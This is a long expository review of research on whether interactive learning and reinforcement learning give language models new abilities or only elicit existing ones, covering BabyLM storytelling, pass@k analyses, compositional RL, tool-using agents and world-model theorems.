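The most favourable result for interaction comes from storytelling. Mayer Martins and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models on BabyLM text and then had them continue a story that began "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". A larger model acted as the teacher and gave each story up to three points apiece for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these points with a length bonus that could make up to 29% of the total.

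After this training, a model pretrained on 90 million words earned an average of 2.3 points, more than a model pretrained on 500 million words earned without it. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of pretraining.

That figure makes interaction look more efficient than it was. The 1 million words include only what the model read, which was mostly the same opening repeated, and exclude the about 20 million words it wrote. The interactive training took 20 hours on a graphics processor, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than 10. The teacher that supplied the rewards also gave the final scores, so part of the gain may reflect what that teacher tends to score highly, which pretraining did not optimize for.

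Storytelling practice had little effect on standard BabyLM test scores. The clearest exception was entity tracking, which tests whether a model can follow what happens to people and objects in a text. The most heavily pretrained model's score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, perhaps because writing a coherent story requires the same skill. Three of the four PPO rewards in Padovani and colleagues' experiment also improved entity tracking, but the fourth, which was based on matching words, nearly halved the score.

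A model needs some language before it can benefit from a teacher. In the storytelling experiment, a model pretrained on 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but they still scored almost zero. The benefit appeared only with about 50 million words or more. Liu and colleagues saw consistent effects starting at 1 million words, but their networks only had to produce short utterances. Both results fit the fact that RL can strengthen only what a model already produces some of the time.

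### What the models lack

One reply to these disappointing results is that the simulations leave out what makes interaction useful to infants. *Models of human learning should capture the complexity of natural communication* argues that "children do not learn language from language alone" but from social interactions with many kinds of cues. For example, an infant and a caregiver can look at the same dog, and when the infant wants something, the caregiver's answer may contain new words.

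Adding perception has not helped so far. BabyLM had a track for models that learn from images as well as text, and according to Choshen and colleagues, none of its entries beat the organisers' baselines. But BabyLM's images come with written captions, which is very different from a learner and a teacher looking at a scene together and talking about it.

Rewarding a model for communicating successfully has not improved its grammar either. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), Padovani and colleagues had one model summarise a passage and another answer a question using only the summary. The first model earned a reward if the answer was right. This changed how the first model wrote but did not improve its scores on linguistic benchmarks. The reason to communicate was still artificial, since the researchers supplied the passage and the question.

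Most of these experiments reduced a response to a number, and this lack of content seems a more serious gap. Some systems do supply content, with mixed results. In the BabyLM example where a teacher rewrote the student's text, the student did slightly worse on BLiMP than a model that learned by prediction alone, according to Mayer Martins and colleagues. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a teacher rewrite the student's turns in a dialogue and trained the student to prefer the rewrites. Its replies became more grammatical and cohesive, but it still had trouble responding to what the other speaker had said. Adapting the teacher's language to the student's level added little.

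Shared attention may be the hardest benefit to reproduce in text models, because they don't have the problem it solves. A well-timed reply helps an infant notice the right word while looking at the right object. A language model processes every word in its training text and has no object to look at, so good timing doesn't help it. This suggests that when a responsive teacher doesn't help a text model, we learn little about whether one helps a child.

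Bazin and colleagues give another reason for caution in comparing these models with children. Small GPT-2 models reached the same BLiMP score whether they trained on speech to children or on Wikipedia, so they may learn grammar differently from children. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may also respond to something the text leaves out, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

The experiments on infants and models also tested different parts of language. The infants learned words and sound patterns, while the models were mostly tested on grammar. Ziqiao Ma, Zekun Wang and Joyce Chai studied word learning in a model and found that interaction did help. Their student model tried to continue a text, a more advanced model demonstrated its own continuation, and the student received a reward based on how advanced its attempt was. Padovani and colleagues report that the student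 learned words better than a model trained only by prediction. The measure was how well the student predicted sentences containing the words, so it doesn't show that the student knew what the words referred to.

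## Does reinforcement learning teach abilities that pretraining did not?

Reinforcement learning (RL) on text problems often only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. But in some controlled experiments, it has taught models to combine skills into solutions they almost never produced before. Whether RL teaches a new ability depends largely on what the model can do when RL begins, and on how many failed attempts count as proof that it lacked the ability.

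In most of these experiments, a program scores each answer 1 or 0, and the model gets no other feedback. The experiments therefore show what a model gains from making its own attempts and having them scored, but not what richer feedback would add.

### Counting more than one attempt

An ordinary test score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is correct. To tell elicitation from expansion, researchers also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If RL has only made rare successes common, the base model should match the RL-trained model given enough attempts.

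Making exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead sample a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and $k$ is 3, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

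Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, and after RL it solves one on 90% of attempts but never solves the other.

| | pass@1 | pass@14 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 51% | 96% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as likely as the base model to be right on its first attempt, but the base model does better when both get 14 or more attempts. This could happen if the habits that RL strengthens on the first problem make the model less likely to use the approach that sometimes solved the second.

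### The evidence for elicitation

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The mathematics experiments compared base models with versions that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. The RL versions did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version did.

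They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed both measures, on the problems used for RL and on others from the same collection.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

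On the other problems, most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four. The drop is partly because RL makes a model's answers less varied. But when Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of an RL model's output to match the base model's, the RL model still fell behind.

The two versions also tended to solve the same problems. Of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a set of programming problems, the RL version solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those.

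A model might reach a correct number by luck, especially with hundreds of attempts. Guessing can't explain much of the programming result, because a program has to pass a series of tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly.

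Passive training did better on this measure. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger teacher can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas RL is limited to those the base model already has. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason partly through RL, so the model that imitated it benefited indirectly from RL.

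In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that models in the Qwen family improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random or wrong. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have drawn on what the models already knew, which is further evidence for elicitation.

Clay and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 mathematics prompts. They argue that a model's most common answers also receive the most random rewards, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. That helps only if those tendencies are good. When they trained a version of OLMo 3, an open model, with random rewards, its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%. When they trained the Qwen model on 10,000 varied prompts instead of the original 100, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. The effect of random rewards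 therefore explains little about RL in general, but it shows that a higher score from a Qwen model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

### The evidence for expansion

In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. Such proofs show that models can go beyond known results, but not what RL contributed. To find that out, researchers need tasks simple enough that they know what the model could do before RL.

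Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that experiments like Yue's leave RL little to add, because the base models can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. An average over easy and hard problems can also hide a gain on the hard ones. So they invented 25 functions that alter a string of characters, for example by reordering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They used ordinary prediction to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function. Then they trained it with RL on problems that applied one function to the result of another, telling it only whether its final answer was right.

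The comparison method was rejection fine-tuning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by predicting their text. All the tests used functions that the model had learned in the first stage but that had not appeared in the second.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
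| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy with four functions from 1% to 15%, though the model had never practised with more than two. The same training helped with Countdown, a number puzzle, as long as the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations. The model seems to have learned something general about working through nested steps. After RL, it ignored or misread the nesting much less often, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in a single function.

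Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further and controlled all of a small model's training data. They pretrained it on an invented grammar in which certain strings can shrink to a single letter. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" reduces in two steps, first to "bc" and then to "a". During RL, the model received a long string and earned a reward for ending on the right letter. It had to finish within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

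The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". It first got better at the single steps and only later began to merge them.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then stalled. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, but many broke the rules of the grammar. The difference comes from what each method does with failures. The RL algorithm in most of these experiments, GRPO, makes several attempts at each problem and compares them. Suppose $s$ attempts succeed and $f$ fail, and some habit appears in $s_h$ of the successes and $f_h$ of the failures. The push on that habit is then proportional to

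$$\frac{s_h}{s} - \frac{f_h}{f}$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in 1 of 4 successes and 6 of 12 failures, its share of successes minus its share of failures is 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, so RL makes the shortcut rarer. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the shortcut from the one success that contains it. Both methods use the model's own attempts and the same checker, so the comparison is good evidence that learning from failures can add something that prediction on successes doesn't.

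The experiment's weakness is its length limit. With more room, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems step by step, so RL added a shorter route, though not just a list of memorised strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. Four levels, each with 40 problems, were too long to solve one step at a time. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at these levels respectively within 16 attempts, while the version before RL rarely solved any in 1,024. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly applied one shortcut that training had never required.

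Two other results are often cited on this side of the argument. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, which argues that much longer RL can make some problems solvable that the base model fails despite extensive sampling. Longer training had the opposite effect in Yue's own run, so length alone can't be enough. According to Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found in 2025 that RL generalised beyond its training examples in tasks where supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tended to memorise them. That is an advantage, but it is different from gaining a new ability, since a model can apply an old ability to new cases. Chu's group also found that SFT before RL helped establish the form of the answers and some initial behaviour.

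### Starting RL during pretraining

Developers normally apply RL at the end of training, when a model has already trained on many worked solutions. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested the effect of applying it earlier. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy further in several ways, using problems similar to those in GSM8K.

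After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% in the runs that succeeded. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL at pass@1, although the model had never seen a worked solution to the practice problems.

The effect of RL on pass@32 depended on whether SFT came first. Applied directly to a pretrained copy, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which Bansal and colleagues call expansion. After SFT, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which they call sharpening. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so the model had less left to learn from RL, which mostly refined what it had already learned.

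This doesn't fully explain Yue's results, because Yue's mathematics models had no SFT before RL either and still fell behind their base models. The base models in Yue's experiments had far more pretraining, which may have included many worked solutions and so had the same effect as SFT. Alternatively, Bansal and colleagues may have allowed too few attempts, since they stopped at 32 and some of Yue's base models needed hundreds to catch up. A gain at pass@32 shows that the trained model can solve more problems within 32 attempts, but the base model might still solve them within 1,000.

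The same experiment shows how far passive data can replace practice. The dataset averages about 23 correct solutions per problem. SFT on one solution per problem did worse than RL at pass@1, but SFT on all of them beat RL at pass@8 and pass@32, and adding RL afterwards gave the best pass@1. Seeing many solutions evidently gave the model a wider range of approaches than it found through its own attempts. But Bansal and colleagues point out that producing those solutions usually takes costly human work or a stronger model.

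SFT also lowered scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while RL left them nearly unchanged. When Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from RL and SFT at every step, the model kept its general abilities and had the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, though its pass@1 was lower.

On harder competition problems, RL applied directly was less effective. A model four times as large started higher but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the gain. The copies with the highest pass@k before RL also tended to have the highest afterwards.

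### What a model needs before RL begins

Other experiments on combining skills were less encouraging than Yuan's. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed two together, and they stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded the models for combining skills, and their own model also failed when it practised only single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports them with its finding that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills much more than practice on separate skills improved the combined tasks.

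Rewarding combinations isn't always enough, though. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL practice on chains of three to five small algebra problems taught models to solve them only if the models had seen some two-part chains during SFT. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could solve every part. In Ma and Anand's *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, a handful of SFT examples that no shortcut could solve taught models to combine operations in programming tasks. RL preserved this ability but never extended it to deeper combinations.

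Qu reconciles much of this by asking whether, before RL, a model ever produces a complete solution in a realistic number of attempts and whether it can carry out each component separately.

| Qu's name for the situation | Complete solutions before RL | Components | Likely effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | At least occasional | Mastered | Makes success reliable, mostly raising pass@1 |
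| Composition-limited | Very rare or absent | Mastered | Can teach the combination, but only if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or absent | Some missing | Little, until other training supplies what is missing |

To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 41785 gives 17854 and then 47854. Each test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Some models also saw a few worked sequences before RL. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL.

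| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F, G and 100 sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F, G and 300 sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Both Qwen models could carry out F and G almost perfectly but learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a whole correct sequence and so never earned a reward. Imitating a hundred examples was enough for them to start learning from RL.

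On this account, Yue's models were in the first situation, because the base models could already solve most problems on some attempts, so RL mainly amplified existing abilities. Yuan's model was in the second situation but close to the first, since it solved about 5% of the three-function problems before RL. The models in *Select and Improve* that had seen no chains probably never got a whole chain right. Ma and Anand's result is harder to explain this way, because their models could already combine operations before RL but still did not learn deeper combinations.

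Qu's tests of separate components can also mislead. Models trained on G only inside worked sequences almost always failed when asked for G alone. Yet models trained on 300 such sequences solved a few of the test problems, and RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing the components improves predictions beyond checking for complete solutions. The experiments also involve only tiny models and two operations.

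### Does "never in k attempts" mean the ability is absent?

Failing a problem 1,024 times in a row shows only that success is rare. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. RL training involves far more attempts than that. In Yue's 450-step run, the model wrote 1,024 answers per step, or about 460,000 in all. If one in 10,000 were correct, the model would have had about 46 correct answers to learn from.

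Something like this happened to Gemma in Qu's experiment. Before RL, it failed all 9,600 of its attempts at the test problems. But Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes probably allowed RL to work, so the ability that looked new on the test was already weakly present in practice.

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with an ability because it succeeded once, since even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Yue and colleagues argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic number, but one correct answer in 1,000 is of little use to someone who can't recognise it.

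Elicitation is harder to distinguish from expansion when solutions are long. Li and Liu separate answers that are merely rare from those that require a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 170,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is about 0.6%. If RL raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. This is elicitation if we count steps, because the model could already do each of them, but it is expansion by any practical standard if we count whole solutions. Yue and Yuan disagree partly about whether to count steps or solutions.

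With a success rate that low, a model would almost never earn a reward for a complete solution. It can instead learn the same steps from easier problems. Yuan's model trained on problems with two functions and improved on problems with four, and 60% of the RL problems in Abdulsalam's grammar were short enough to solve one step at a time.

Partial credit can help models learn to do things they rarely manage, as it did when Clay and colleagues taught models a film quotation. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem that it solved about 4% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised its success rate to 10%. When a second model also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92%, and the trained model combined partial steps in ways that differed from the reference solution. But somebody had to know the five results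 in advance, so the reward contained some of the information in a worked solution.

Yue and colleagues suggest looking for that information in the environment instead. They expect that longer exchanges, in which a model can see what went wrong and revise, could give it experience that was missing from its pretraining.

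## Does practice with tools and environments teach more than practice in text?

A model that practises with tools can learn to find and use information that it could never produce by itself, and its success rate on long tasks sometimes rises a lot. There is much weaker evidence that such practice gives the model new abilities. Models can also learn a lot about the consequences of actions from records, including records of what others did.

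### What a tool adds

When a model practises with a tool, some of the text in each attempt comes from outside. Let $h_t$ be everything the model has read and written by step $t$, $a_t$ the action it takes, such as a search query, and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. The probability of a whole attempt is

$$P(\text{attempt}) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

RL changes only the first factor, which belongs to the model, and not the second, which belongs to the environment. But each observation becomes part of what the model has read, so every later action can depend on it.

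Suppose someone asks a model for the nationality of a film's director, and the model knows nothing about the film. It searches for the title and finds that the director is, say, Ana Ruiz. It then searches for her name and reads that she is Chilean. The model could not have written the second query without the first result. If each attempt starts afresh and allows only one search, even a thousand attempts won't help, because the model may find the director's name every time but can't then look her up.

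A model that misses the second step can still succeed by chance. If it has a 1% chance per attempt of guessing the name and searching for it directly, it has about a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts. So researchers have to measure how far extra attempts can make up for the missing step.

### Two hundred questions and a search tool

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, did this by adding a second parameter, $T$, to pass@k. PASS@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt can interact with the tool for up to $T$ rounds. With $T = 0$, it is ordinary pass@k.

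They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they call the base model, although its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. The model's search tool returned the best match from ten paragraphs, two of which contained the evidence. They trained one copy with RL on 200 questions, giving a reward of 1 for each right answer. They trained another copy with SFT on one worked example for each of the same questions.

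The test had three types of problem, with 100 of each. Comparison questions need two searches, but the model can write both queries from the question alone. Bridge questions, such as the one about the director, need a second query that depends on the first result. On both types, the model could search up to five times per attempt. The third type was mathematics without a tool, which neither copy had practised. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with its accuracy on a single attempt in brackets.

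| Type of problem | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 (43%) | 89 (43%) | 84 (43%) |
| Comparison questions | 82 (19%) | 85 (40%) | 86 (28%) |
| Bridge questions | 77 (36%) | 73 (27%) | 81 (34%) |

On bridge questions, the RL model solved five problems that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. Its lead also grew as the models were given more attempts, whereas in Yue's experiments on text problems the starting models caught up. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL with tools expands what a model can do.

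Five against one is too small a difference to support that. If each of the six problems were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems, the RL model gained three and lost three without having practised any mathematics, which shows how easily results on individual problems can change by chance. The lead on bridge questions also depended on when training stopped. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the RL model solved 78, only one more than the starting model.

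The second search mattered less than the example of the director suggests. The starting model solved only three of the 100 bridge questions without searching, so it seldom knew the answer already. It solved 67 with one search per attempt and 76 with two, and further searches added almost nothing. There were only ten paragraphs to choose from, so a single query may often have found the one the model needed.

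RL did not teach the model to make longer chains of searches either, since its results also levelled off at about two searches. Zhai and colleagues found that, on the five newly solved problems, the starting model usually retrieved the right intermediate name but then failed to use it properly, while the RL model copied the name straight into its next query. The researchers describe the change as a shift of probability towards strategies the model already had. Again, whether that is a new ability depends on whether we count steps or whole solutions.

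### Practice compared with imitation

The difference between RL and SFT is harder to attribute to chance. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the SFT model missed, and the reverse happened once. A split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each question. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both copies trained on the same 200 questions.

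But the two copies learned from different data. The RL model learned from about 16,000 of its own attempts, while the SFT model learned from 200 demonstrations that the researchers built from a template, using annotations that identified the right paragraphs. The SFT model then produced about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a problem, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. The SFT model may have done worse because it learned a narrow routine. A yoked control would train a second copy to imitate the RL model's searches and answers, in the order the RL model produced them. Without one, the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better and more varied data.

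The quality of demonstrations can make a large difference. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on two sets of examples of mathematics done with a code tool. One set consisted of written solutions edited to replace some steps with tool calls. The other recorded complete episodes of tool use, including failed calls and recovery from them. On problems from a 2025 competition, the model averaged 3.7% after training on the edited solutions and 29.8% after training on the complete episodes. The sets also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a passive learner benefits from seeing how another agent responded to a tool's output.

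Before this training, the same model scored 47.4% without the tool and 16.3% with it, so a tool doesn't help a model that uses it badly. After SFT on real episodes and then RL, it scored 70.0% with the tool. No copy of the model practised for as long in text alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tool.

Yu and colleagues also found that RL could raise average accuracy and pass@32 together, by more than ten points each, which they attribute to the outside information that tools bring in. But their baseline version of RL, which limited changes to the model more tightly, showed the familiar trade-off between the two measures even with the same tool, so the details of the algorithm evidently matter too. When they started from a model already trained to reason at length, it gradually stopped using the tool during RL and reasoned entirely in text.

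### Learning what actions lead to

RL usually rewards only the outcome of an attempt. The observations along the way show what each action did, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Two methods from 2026 train the model to predict these observations as well.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first lets a model act in an environment and records what happened after each action. The model then reads the history and an action, reasons about it, and writes a prediction $\hat{s}$ of the next observation $s$. A separate embedding model $E$ turns both texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and the reward is

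$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ sets how far apart the two meanings may be. In one example, a model looking for a knife considers going to a kitchen countertop and predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The actual countertop holds two butterknives, two forks, a spoon, some bottles and several other things. The prediction has most of the right idea but few of the exact words.

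The researchers tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. They also tested it with an 8-billion-parameter model in τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers by talking to them and using tools.

| Training | Success in ALFWorld (%) | Success in τ²-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SFT on the next observations | 2.8 | 27.9 |
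| Rewards for predicting the next observation | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on the model's own successes | 34.4 | 33.3 |
| RL on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction rewards, then RL on task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT on expert demonstrations | 82.5 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict made the models better at acting, although that stage included no feedback on whether they had completed a task. Their predictions also improved. Human judges, who did not know which model had written each one, accepted 11% of the ALFWorld predictions before training and 67% after. In τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 25% to 9%.

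The last row is evidence against the claim that practice is necessary. Imitating good demonstrations led to about the same task success as RL in ALFWorld and higher success in τ²-Bench. The τ²-Bench demonstrations came from a much larger model, so this method needs a capable expert to imitate. When a model had only its own attempts to learn from, RL did far better in ALFWorld than imitating the successful ones. But RL also kept generating new attempts as the model improved, so the comparison doesn't show whether fresh data or learning from failures made the difference.

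Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, trained models to predict and to act at the same time. For each step of the agent's own attempts, they added two terms to the RL loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \lambda \log p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \lambda \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first new term trains the model to predict what an action will do, and the second trains it to infer which action produced a change. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 or 0.2 and falls to zero, so the model trains mainly on the task towards the end.

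With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 72.8% to 77.4% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.0% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The ALFWorld gain is not much larger than the variation between training runs, but the method also raised success with a larger model and with a stronger RL algorithm. Models trained this way also did about two to four percentage points better in unfamiliar rooms. Keeping $\lambda$ constant removed much of the benefit.

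Ordinary prediction of the next observation helped here but hurt in the previous experiment, possibly because Wang and colleagues gave it a small weight and trained the model to act throughout. The earlier experiment trained its model only to reproduce observations word for word, including arbitrary labels such as "butterknife 2", without reasoning first. RL on task success later reversed the loss, bringing that model to 80.4% in ALFWorld.

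### Does the learner have to act?

Zhu points out that choosing actions and predicting their results are two parts of one joint distribution:

$$p(a, s' \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The first part depends on who is acting, but the second doesn't if $s$ describes the situation completely. A drawer opens the same way whoever pulls it, so in principle the second part can be learned from anyone's records. But the records have to include the relevant actions, and any hidden reason for an action can bring back the confounding that misled the hospital watcher.

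The method with prediction rewards comes close to learning from records alone. The model acts in the environment only to collect the data, and while it learns to predict, its answers don't affect what it sees next. A control model trained on the same records, but rewarded only for correctly formatted answers, reached just 15.1% in ALFWorld. The benefit therefore came from scoring predictions against what had really happened, rather than from exposure to the records.

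The researchers also replaced the model's own records with those of a scripted player. On ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms, success rose from 16.2% without training to 26.5% with the scripted records and 34.4% with the model's own. Training on another player's actions thus produced a little over half of the gain. The model's own records may have been more useful because they covered the situations it tended to get into. A lack of such coverage is also why the passive network in the Atari experiments fell behind.

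That advantage depended on careful selection; without it, a weak model can learn less from its own records than from those of a more competent source. About 43% of the 7-billion-parameter model's actions were invalid, and when the researchers stopped filtering out easy examples, training on the model's own records cut success to 3.1%. Training on the scripted records, which contained no invalid actions, still gave 22.0% without the filtering.

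Wang and colleagues used only the agent's current attempts in these comparisons, so their results don't show whether older records, or another agent's, would have worked as well. The environment can also be a model's prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to simulate the environments in which agents work, and reports substantial gains on three benchmarks from controlling the simulation. An agent that practises in such a simulator still interacts, but the predictions it learns from may be wrong.

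### Why capable agents must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an internal model of its environment. This limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent doesn't need such a model because it can keep consulting the world itself. His argument is attractive for language models with tools, which can search again or rerun a program whenever they are unsure.

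Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules don't change. Its goals consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then someone who sees only which actions it chooses for which goals can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

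$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot is pushing a door that sticks. If it raises its left arm first, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in 100 pushes. If it raises its right arm first, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. Its first movement shows which result it treats as more likely. If each push opens the door 70% of the time, a perfect agent will bet on "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 69 and switch at 70. The switching point therefore reveals the probability, even if nothing inside the robot looks like a table of probabilities.

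For $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error can be as large as 0.23 if the agent handles goals with up to 10 sub-goals, but no more than 0.07 if it handles goals with up to 101. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate information about its environment. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

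The theorem links a world model to competence however the agent became competent, whether through RL, imitation or programming by hand. In the researchers' demonstration, the agent learned from records of random actions in an environment with 20 states. With longer records, it could handle longer goals, and the world model the researchers extracted from its choices became more accurate. The agent didn't choose the actions in its data, although random actions are unusually good data because they aren't chosen for hidden reasons.

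Real agents rarely meet the theorem's conditions. The demonstration agent failed completely at some goals, but the model extracted from it was still accurate on average, so the result seems to hold somewhat beyond the formal assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't observe their whole environment. For agents that randomise, the guarantee holds only if the agent achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and the error bound is looser.

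The proof shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but it does not show whether the agent uses it to plan, so it establishes less about understanding than the paper's title may suggest. It also does not guarantee that the agent knows every cause. If two things always change together, an agent can pursue any goal in its usual environment without knowing which influences the other, though it may need to know once the environment changes.

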